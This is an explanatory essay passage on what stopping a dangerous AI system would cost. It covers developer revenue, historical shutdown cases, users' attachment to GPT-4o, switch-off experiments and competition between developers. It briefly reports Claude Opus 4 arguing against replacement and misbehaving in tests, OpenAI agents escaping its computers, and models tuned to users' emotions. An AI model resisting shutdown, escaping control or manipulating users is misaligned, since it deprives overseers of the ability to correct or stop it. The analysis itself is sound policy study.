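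Customers depend less on any single model than on AI in general, because many can switch to a competitor's model. Stopping every equally dangerous model would remove more of the risk than stopping one, but it would also take away the substitutes. With ten such models, stopping all of them would remove ten times as much risk as stopping one, so it would be the better trade only if customers lost less than ten times as much.

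### What developers and their customers would lose

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A report in August had put it at just over $40 billion, so the newer figure may be unreliable. If it is right, OpenAI takes in about $190 million a day. Reuters, also citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $180 million a day.

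Pausing training does not reduce this income. Withdrawing one model might also cost the company fairly little, if customers move to its other models. The company loses the full amount only if it withdraws everything it sells.

The table shows what that would mean for a company with revenue of $70 billion a year. It assumes that the company is worth $1 trillion, that a disaster would wipe out all of that value, and that the stop would remove the whole risk.

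| Stop | Sales or value lost | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | No sales | Close to 0%, apart from the cost of delay |
| All products withdrawn for 18 days | $3.5 billion | 0.35% |
| All products withdrawn for six months | $35 billion | 3.5% |
| All products withdrawn for a year | $70 billion | 7% |
| All products withdrawn for good | $1 trillion | 100% |

Lost sales somewhat overstate the damage, because a company that isn't serving customers needs less computing power, though it may still have to pay for the computers. Either way, an 18-day withdrawal looks affordable. A company that cared only about its own value should accept it to avoid a 1% chance of disaster.

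The company's bigger fear is probably that customers won't come back. If the withdrawal permanently reduced the company's value by 5%, it would lose $50 billion, about 14 times the sales it missed. The threshold would then rise to about 5%. A government order that stopped all competitors at once would ease this fear because customers would have nowhere else to go, but it would also leave those customers worse off.

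The customers' losses are harder to estimate. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of surveyed companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before.

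This suggests that many companies could still manage without AI, although a company can depend on a system that doesn't raise its profits. If every insurer uses AI to settle claims cheaply and passes the savings on to customers, none of them earns more, but any insurer that lost its system would be in trouble.

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own models. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. A developer that took a model away from its own staff would slow its research, including its safety work, even if no customer noticed, and the slowdown would not appear in its revenue figures.

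### Six weeks at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came close to ordering the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down. Inspectors at other plants had found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the nozzle could shoot out of the lid, and the reactor would start losing its cooling water.

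On 3 August the NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required switching the reactor off. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until 30 March 2002, when the plant would have to close for refuelling anyway. All six reactors of similar design had already turned out to have cracks.

The NRC's inspector general later reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, the agency's lawyers did not object, and its top official sent the order to the commissioners on 21 November. FirstEnergy had told the NRC what an extra shutdown would cost, that closing the plant might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio, and that the specialists and equipment for the inspection were hard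 to book.

About a week after the order went to the commissioners, a senior NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president and asked whether the company could offer anything to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it slightly cooler until then and take several other precautions. NRC staff met to discuss the offer, and in a first vote three of them wanted to go ahead with the order. For a second vote, the official running the meeting asked whether they thought a nozzle would fail, or anything else serious would happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that this was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order.

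The two votes placed the burden of proof differently. According to the draft order, FirstEnergy had not shown that the plant was safe to run. In the second vote, the staff had to say whether they expected an accident within about 11 weeks, and almost any reactor would pass that test.

When the plant closed in February, inspectors found cracks in five nozzles, much as the staff had predicted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the auditors who work for the US Congress, describes a hole the size of a pineapple that workers found in the steel lid in March. Nobody had been looking for such damage. Acid leaking from the cracked nozzles had eaten through about six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which had begun to bulge, was holding back the reactor's cooling water.

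The inspector general concluded that the NRC staff had agreed to the delay "in large part" to save FirstEnergy money. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners. He wrote that the staff had considered costs only after agreeing that the delay was safe, that they had judged the cracks correctly, and that it was unfair to blame them for corrosion they didn't know about. According to ENR, an engineering magazine, an official in the inspector general's office said the report had not accused the staff of sacrificing safety or giving finances too much weight.

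Meserve has a point about hindsight, but GAO found that the NRC's own risk estimate, though flawed and too low, was still above the level the agency generally accepted, so the staff had a reason to act even without knowing about the hole. The hole also shows that stopping can be worth more than anyone expects, because people who open a machine to check one fault may find a worse one.

Although the NRC sold no electricity, it took FirstEnergy's costs into account because one of its official goals was to avoid placing unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. It may even have worried about those costs more than FirstEnergy did. The company's president said he had told the NRC that the plant would close before the end of the year if the staff remained unconvinced, and that a telephone call would be enough. The NRC official he had spoken to confirmed that the company had offered to close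 without an order.

The planned refuelling also made waiting attractive. A shutdown in December would have meant closing the plant twice in a few months, whereas one in February could be combined with the refuelling. An AI developer with a replacement model almost ready will be in a similar position. Withdrawing the old model today would leave customers with nothing, but withdrawing it in six weeks would barely inconvenience them, so the developer will be tempted to wait even if the danger is greatest during those weeks.

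### The Post Office's Horizon software

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by a Fujitsu subsidiary. Faults in the software could make it look as if money was missing from a branch. The Post Office demanded that the people who ran its branches make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions brought by the Post Office.

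Some people at both companies knew about faults at the time. In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had affected about 60 branches. According to a note of the meeting, branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and court cases in which they disputed its figures might be affected. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office then largely stopped prosecuting, but it did not share this advice with the people convicted in its earlier prosecutions until 2020. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust".

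Switching Horizon off would have severely disrupted more than 11,000 Post Office branches, which used it for everything from selling stamps to paying out pensions and had no other system to fall back on. The Post Office was still using Horizon in 2024 because its replacement was late and over budget.

The Post Office could have prevented most of the harm without switching Horizon off, by keeping the system for everyday business and no longer using its figures as evidence in court. That wouldn't have disrupted any branch or required new software. The branches' need for Horizon therefore can't explain why the prosecutions went on for so long.

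The 2010 note points to a different obstacle, which is that admitting Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on every earlier conviction. Each new conviction therefore made the admission harder. This resembles the scenario in which managers have committed their reputations to a system. An AI company that had repeatedly assured courts or regulators that its model was safe could find even a minor restriction just as hard to announce, because people would ask what else it had got wrong.

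### Japan without its reactors

Japan had 54 nuclear reactors when the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, and they had been producing more than a quarter of its electricity. By May 2012 none of them was running. Two reactors later operated for about a year, but Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

Japan's economy ministry estimated that replacing nuclear power added ¥3.6 trillion to fuel costs in the 2013 financial year. That was about $36 billion at the time, or about $280 for every person in Japan.

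Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) also found, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, that higher electricity prices after the reactors closed led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated that these deaths outnumbered those caused by the nuclear accident itself. If they are right, closing the reactors may have done more harm than good, although nobody can know what accidents it prevented.

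A country can therefore stop using something it depends on heavily, even when the cost is very high. But Japan had alternatives that an AI regulator might lack. Power companies could burn more gas, oil and coal, and factories and households could cut their consumption. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to reduce their peak demand by 15%.

The other advantage was that most of the reactors stopped without anyone ordering them to. Japanese reactors had to close for an inspection about every 13 months. After the disaster, they went offline one by one as their inspections came due, and stayed off because local leaders withheld their consent to restarts. The Davis-Besse reactor, by contrast, would keep running unless the NRC acted. AI models on sale today are more like Davis-Besse, since they normally stay available until somebody withdraws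 them.

Japan kept its nuclear reactors running through decades of warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. It shut them down after a disaster that forced more than 100,000 people from their homes.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Two governments have cut people off from a popular AI system for reasons unrelated to catastrophe, so their cases can show how much users missed it. Italians lost access to ChatGPT at the start of April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data. Access returned in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

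Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the ban as a natural experiment. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in Austria and France, more than 8,000 people in all, using public records from GitHub, a website where people store and share code. If output fell in Italy after the ban but not in the other two countries, the ban was the likely cause.

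The two economists reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Italians also searched more for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and used the Tor anonymity network more. The economists thought programmers had probably lost time finding ways around the ban.

The 50% figure refers only to releases, the finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to download, and these were rare. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the programmers released anything, and the ban lowered this by about 1.2 percentage points. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 9% to one of about 91%. The drop appeared only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on GitHub did not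 change significantly.

The researchers later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered more than 36,000 GitHub users and added Spain to the comparison. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. This time the ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT. In the first two working days of the ban, they were about 10% more likely to record any output.

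One possible explanation is that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. The paper cites an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Some programmers had expected much worse. One Italian wrote that ChatGPT had become an "essential" part of developers' daily routine. People may sincerely overestimate how much they need a tool, so a regulator should not rely on customers' complaints before a shutdown to measure C.

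But the study can't show that stopping AI would cause little disruption today. ChatGPT was only four months old, and few companies had rebuilt their work around it. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. The records also cover only public projects, so they would not show disruption to the private code that most companies write. And the researchers looked at less than two weeks, too short a time for an unfinished project to miss its deadline.

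### The US order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US government agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The order did not affect the public's access to Claude, unlike the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 four months later.

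Most agencies were supposed to stop using Claude immediately, but the Defense Department and some others got six months to phase it out. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude during strikes on Iran within hours of the announcement. The phase-out allowed this, but it shows how deeply the military had built Claude into its work. A federal judge suspended the order in March, so it is hard to know whether six months would have been enough.

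The president had a strong incentive to look decisive, and he was openly angry with Anthropic. He still gave the most time to the department that would have found it hardest to stop using Claude. A government that thought Claude dangerous might face the same pressure to delay, because the agencies that would lose the most from a sudden stop often do the most important work.

Neither the Italian authority nor Trump claimed that the system was about to cause a catastrophe, so their orders are limited evidence of how people would treat a system they thought dangerous. Italians who used a virtual private network to reach ChatGPT were ignoring a dispute about privacy, and they might have behaved differently if they had thought the system could kill them. A six-month phase-out is a sensible way to end a contract with a supplier after a quarrel, but it would be a poor response to a serious danger.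 If a system had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each month, running it for another six months would carry a 5.9% chance of one.

Both orders are better evidence about C than about whether people would accept it. The Italian ban suggests that programmers could do without a new, optional tool for a few days. The Claude order suggests that by 2026 at least one large organisation could not stop using an AI system overnight, even when the president told it to.

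## Users' attachment to AI systems

Some people would object to a shutdown even if an equally useful substitute were ready. They may have grown fond of the system or think that switching it off would harm it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expected resistance of this kind. Such resistance raises C in the stopping rule even where nobody depends on the system economically, because an operator may feel guilty and a company may face angry customers.

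### Robots that ask to stay on

Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a small robot with an expressive face. The players knew they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the order came over a walkie-talkie, the robot began to beg. The player had to turn a dial, which slowed the robot's speech until it fell silent.

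The robot gave either clever or poor advice during the game, and was either polite or pushy. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, but they took an average of 34.5 seconds when it was clever and polite, and 11.8 seconds when it gave poor advice and was pushy. The researchers urged caution about these times because only 8 to 11 people met each version. The clock also ran while the robot was begging, so people may have spent some of that time listening to it.

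In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether the begging itself affected people's decisions to switch a robot off. The 85 participants, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. They worked with it to plan a week's activities and answered questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some of them, and kept strictly to the task with the others. A voice over a loudspeaker then told each person that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared.

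Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 left it on. Only one of the other 42 did. Whether the robot had been chatty made no significant difference. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three pointed out that they had a free choice. Other reasons were curiosity about what it would do next, fear of doing something wrong, and surprise.

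*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 106 people. This time the experimenter told everyone at the start to switch Nao off when they had finished. Again the robot asked them not to, and 33% left it on. The share was similar, at 29% to 36%, whether participants had supervised the robot, worked with it as an equal or only talked with it, according to *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions* (Őrsi, 2024).

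| Experiment | What the experimenter said | Did the robot object? | Left it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartneck and colleagues | Switch it off now | Yes | 0 of 38 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | Yes | 13 of 43 |
| Horstmann and colleagues | You can switch it off if you like | No | 1 of 42 |
| Őrsi and colleagues | Switch it off when you finish | Yes | 33% of 106 |

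Chance can't explain why nobody refused in the first experiment. If each person had been one-third likely to leave the robot on, the odds of all 38 switching it off would have been about one in five million. The order to switch it off may have worked better there because it came just before the decision. But the iCat also looks less human than Nao, and its pleas may have sounded less frightened.

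Other experiments suggest that firm orders strongly influence how people treat robots. Horstmann and colleagues describe one in which an experimenter urged people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks, and every participant gave the maximum. In another, everyone obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer.

The participants in these experiments had no reason to think the robot was dangerous, so even mild sympathy was enough reason to leave it on. Fewer people would probably leave on a system they had reason to think dangerous. But the participants had known the robot for only a few minutes, and its pleas were limited to a short script. People might find it much harder to switch off a system they had talked to every day for a year.

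No published experiment seems to have asked people to shut down a chatbot for good. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes perhaps the closest experiment, in which people talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and then rated how its reply made them feel. But they were only ending a conversation, and people can usually start another the next day.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

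GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5. Many users were upset by the loss. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote of having "cried all morning".

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o but changed its mind within 24 hours and brought the model back for paying subscribers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

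Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during the first days of the campaign to save GPT-4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example by calling it a friend, while 13% described practical dependence, such as a business built around it. About 6% did both. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who join such a campaign are likely to be unusually fond of the model.

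The protest later grew. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, dated between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. About 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% complained that nothing else was as good. These percentages are approximate, partly because Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts.

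On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Protest posts then peaked, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and let users adjust those models' warmth. It acknowledged that some people would find losing GPT-4o frustrating.

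The 0.1% figure may understate GPT-4o's following. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and most users could no longer choose the model because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. If one user in 20 was a subscriber, about 2% of subscribers were still choosing it every day.

OpenAI did not switch GPT-4o off completely. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says software developers can still use it through the company's API, which connects their programs to OpenAI's models.

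The protest delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT by 190 days. OpenAI lost little by waiting, since there was no emergency and subscribers were paying for access. When it removed the model in February, it had better substitutes to offer and had given two weeks' notice. A company that had to withdraw a dangerous model overnight would be in a position more like OpenAI's in August, when users had no warning and disliked the replacement.

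OpenAI had some safety concerns about GPT-4o. It had already withdrawn one update that flattered users, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. In November 2025 an employee wrote that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the trait that makes such a model unhealthy for some users also makes it harder to withdraw. Users might be less loyal to a model that was dangerous because it was good at hacking.

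### If the system has interests of its own

Someone who feels no affection for an AI system may still worry that switching it off would wrong it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists this among the drawbacks of retiring models, but describes the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences as the most speculative of them. Models can also argue against being switched off, as Claude Opus 4 did in fictional test scenarios where it faced being taken offline and replaced. It misbehaved when a scenario left it no other way to avoid this.

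People's beliefs about minds may affect whether they switch off a machine. Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Nicolas Spatola in which people who believed that mind and body are separate were more likely to switch off a protesting robot, while people who thought a mind could arise from computation were more likely to leave it on.

Two more quantities add this concern to the stopping rule. Let q be the probability that the system has interests, and W be how bad the stop would be for it, measured in the same units as C. The threshold becomes:

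**stopping threshold = (C + q × W) / (s × k × L)**

In the first example of a stopping threshold, stopping the system cost $10 billion, the harm would cost $10 trillion, and the threshold was 0.1%. Suppose the decider now thinks there is a 10% chance that the system has interests, and that destroying it would then be as bad as losing $200 billion. This adds $20 billion to the expected cost of stopping, so the threshold triples to 0.3%.

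People can take a system's interests seriously and still stop it if it is dangerous enough, just as they lock up violent criminals without doubting that prisoners have interests. But someone who put W as high as the loss of millions of human lives might refuse to stop a system that was quite likely to do serious harm.

### Keeping the weights

A developer can make a shutdown less final by keeping the model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of any model its staff used heavily from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said this would ensure it wasn't "irreversibly closing any doors". It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it didn't commit to acting on those preferences.

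Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, considered these steps better than anything he had seen from other AI companies.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which paying users can still talk to even though it was formally retired on 5 January 2026. In its retirement interview the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings", and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it chose this model partly because many users loved it. It has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. Nobody should keep a dangerous model available, so the relevant promise for one would be to store its weights, which is also much cheaper.

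If the person deciding in the example thinks storing a system is only a tenth as bad for it as destroying it, concern for its interests adds $2 billion instead of $20 billion, and the threshold falls from 0.3% to 0.12%.

However, protesters can more easily overturn a stop that is easy to reverse, as GPT-4o's users did in August 2025. If public pressure has a 30% chance of bringing the system back before anyone has made it safe, the stop removes only 70% of the risk. The threshold then rises to 0.17%, still well below the threshold for destroying the system.

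How a system is shut down may also matter. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to take an interest in their work. Most of those who saw all its motors cut out at once described the arm as though it had died, while most of those who saw it slowly fold up first said it had gone to sleep. The experiment measured how people interpreted the shutdown, so it can't show that a gentler one would make them more willing to press the button. But "asleep" is a fair description of a model whose weights are in storage, and a company that described a model's withdrawal this way might meet less resistance.

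### How strong the effect is

Attachment seems a much weaker obstacle than lost revenue. In every experiment most people switched the robot off, even when it begged them not to, and OpenAI eventually removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT during the largest protest in its defence. The users who loved GPT-4o could complain or cancel their subscriptions, but they didn't control the machines it ran on.

Attachment would matter more if the people who could switch the system off felt it too. Anthropic says that Opus 3 also had admirers inside the company. If three operators must all agree to switch a system off, and each independently has a one-in-three chance of refusing, as in the experiment by Őrsi and colleagues, the chance that they switch it off is about 30%.

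## Competition between developers and between states

A developer willing to accept the losses from stopping may still doubt that stopping would reduce the risk much, because a rival with an equally dangerous system may carry on. In terms of the stopping rule, the developer may think that s, the share of the risk that one party's stop removes, is small.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. The experts rated competition between developers or states as severe as any other risk. If companies and governments carried on as before, they saw a 16.6% chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments took practical precautions, competition was no longer among the risks that the experts put above 10%.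 These figures are opinions about a broad category, but they suggest that the panel thought people could make competition less dangerous.

### A game with two developers

Suppose that A and B run equally dangerous AI systems. Each will earn $10 billion over the next year if both carry on. If only one stops, it earns nothing, and the other takes some of its customers and earns $15 billion. If both stop, customers have nowhere else to go and most of them wait, so each developer still earns $8 billion in the end. Each running system adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $100 billion. After subtracting the expected losses, the results in billions of dollars are:

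| | B keeps running | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps running** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 10, B: −5 |
| **A stops** | A: −5, B: 10 | A: 8, B: 8 |

Whatever B does, A does better by running its system. If B runs, A expects to earn nothing instead of losing $5 billion, and if B stops, A expects to earn $10 billion instead of $8 billion. B is in the same position, so both keep running and expect to earn nothing, although each would get $8 billion if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here even though neither developer has misjudged the danger.

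The best choice changes as the systems become more dangerous:

| Chance of disaster from each system | Best choice if the rival runs | Best choice if the rival stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Run | Run | Both run, and both prefer this |
| 1% to 7% | Run | Run | Both run, though both would prefer that both stop |
| 7% to 10% | Run | Stop | Each copies what it expects the other to do |
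| Above 10% | Stop | Stop | Both stop without any agreement |

The stopping rule gives the same answers. A developer that stops alone gives up $10 billion to remove half of the total risk, so stopping is worthwhile only if the total risk exceeds 20%. If both developers stop, each gives up $2 billion and all of the risk disappears, so the threshold is 2%, ten times lower. A factor of two comes from s, the share of the risk removed, and a factor of five comes from C, the amount given up, because a company keeps most of its customers if its rival also stops.

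In Katja Grace's game, holding back is the best choice whatever the rival does only if the chance of disaster exceeds 90%, because two builders are no more dangerous than one. Here each system adds its own risk, so a developer always reduces the danger by stopping. That assumption is reasonable when the fault is in one company's model. Grace's version fits better if any developer's next model would be uncontrollable and a single one could kill everyone.

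More competitors increase the overall risk. If ten developers faced the same incentives and each system had a 9% chance of causing a disaster, none would stop alone, even though the chance of at least one disaster would be about 61%.

Developers may also disagree about the danger. If developer A thinks each system has a 12% chance of causing a disaster and developer B thinks 5%, A switches off its system, while B, which is less worried, stays in business and takes A's customers.

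### What rivals did during the pauses

OpenAI's September training pause gave competitors an opportunity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Tech Trenches, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training.

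The release dates support the game's prediction less than they seem to. Arab News reports that OpenAI announced the pause on a Friday, which was 25 September, so Anthropic could not have timed Opus 5.5 to take advantage of it. Companies also plan launches well in advance, after most of the training is over. The releases show that rivals did not hold back in sympathy. Showing that they tried to exploit the pause would require evidence that they trained new models faster because of it, and no such evidence is public.

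Rivals also released models during Anthropic's own delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's plans, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in the same period, but Anthropic was still competing and launched new models of its own in November.

Anthropic's six-week delay would still use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and the company may have lost more than that earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

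So developers do sometimes stop alone, which the two-developer game predicts only above 10%. One reason is that their existing products stayed on sale, so C was far lower than in the game. Another is that s was probably high. OpenAI paused because its agents were escaping from its own computers, and it could end that danger whatever Google did. Anthropic delayed its next model mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's behaviour. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to stop a system when a competitor's system posed the same danger and was certain to keep running.

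### The calls to slow down together

In their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees asked for tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, not for a pause. They described their employers as being in much the same position as the players in the game, with each company and country under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" in a comment quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

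Other signatories were less sure about slowing down at all. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. He signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

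Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed to match Anthropic's promise to let in independent evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

A company that endorses a joint slowdown gives up nothing until the others agree to one. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would want such an agreement, so their endorsements may well be sincere, but they are poor evidence that any of them would stop alone. Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead, as Semafor reported in February.

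Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, gives a rough idea of how much rivalry matters. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic would really accept the longer wait once its competitors had to, competition cuts its wait to roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. But this comparison favours Anthropic, because it is easier to propose a longer wait than to comply with one.

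Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on the same day. Under their plan, companies would have to prove their safeguards work before building AI that exceeds human intelligence by more than an agreed amount. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but their smaller competitors can't. Eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

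Zvi Mowshowitz raises a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes that its good practices will spread to other companies, but he argues that by building ever more powerful models, it also pushes them to go faster. If he is right, a company that warns about the race while staying at the front of it may still increase the risk.

Companies that tried to stop by private agreement could also end up in court. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit that accuses the four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development. Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to supply less. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, has suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration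 And Antitrust* points out that the official guidance on sharing information about cyber threats does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. A law requiring every developer to stop would avoid this problem and also bind those that had refused to sign a voluntary agreement.

### How governments could lose the option

Governments that wait too long may no longer be able to make everyone stop. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers how this could happen. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

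Barnett imagines an agreement under which states ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and let other states check. People could keep using existing models that were safe enough. He then lists 15 developments that could make the agreement unworkable, in four groups:

| Group | Developments | Almost impossible to reverse, in Barnett's judgement |
|---|---|---|
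| Loss of control over chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or new production, or someone defeats the monitoring | None |
| Limits on training stop working | Training spreads across many small sites, methods improve, new approaches appear, or limits on research fail | Better methods; new approaches, including running models for longer to make them more capable |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run without human help | All three |
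| Loss of political support | Society depends on AI, companies lobby, states refuse inspections, nobody enforces the rules, or world politics changes | None |

He rates four of the 15 as reversible, including company influence and a refusal to accept inspections, and six as difficult to reverse. The ratings are his own judgement and not entirely consistent, because he also writes that a wide spread of chips might be irreversible in practice.

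Better methods reduce the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model. Estimates of the improvement range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 in five years at the low estimate, or about 30 in two years at the high one. Inspectors may never find a building with 30 chips, though they can easily find one with 100,000.

A model that already exists is harder still to control. Developers need thousands of chips to train one but only a few to run it. A state that deleted its model could not prove this to a rival, because the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many different chips, and many saved versions from earlier stages. Even if a secure log recorded every copy, the developer might have extracted the weights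 another way. Barnett calls verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

In the two-developer game, if each system has an 8% chance of causing a disaster, a developer should stop only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Two states might both want to stop and still keep their systems running because neither could make the other that sure. They could more easily agree not to train a dangerous model in the first place, since a large training run is much harder to hide than a drive holding a copy of a model.

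Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies. A critic could reply that this reasoning justifies restrictions at any time, however weak the evidence of danger. But he recommends measures that keep a halt possible without imposing one, such as keeping track of chips and giving officials a view into AI companies. He thinks these would be fairly cheap today.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

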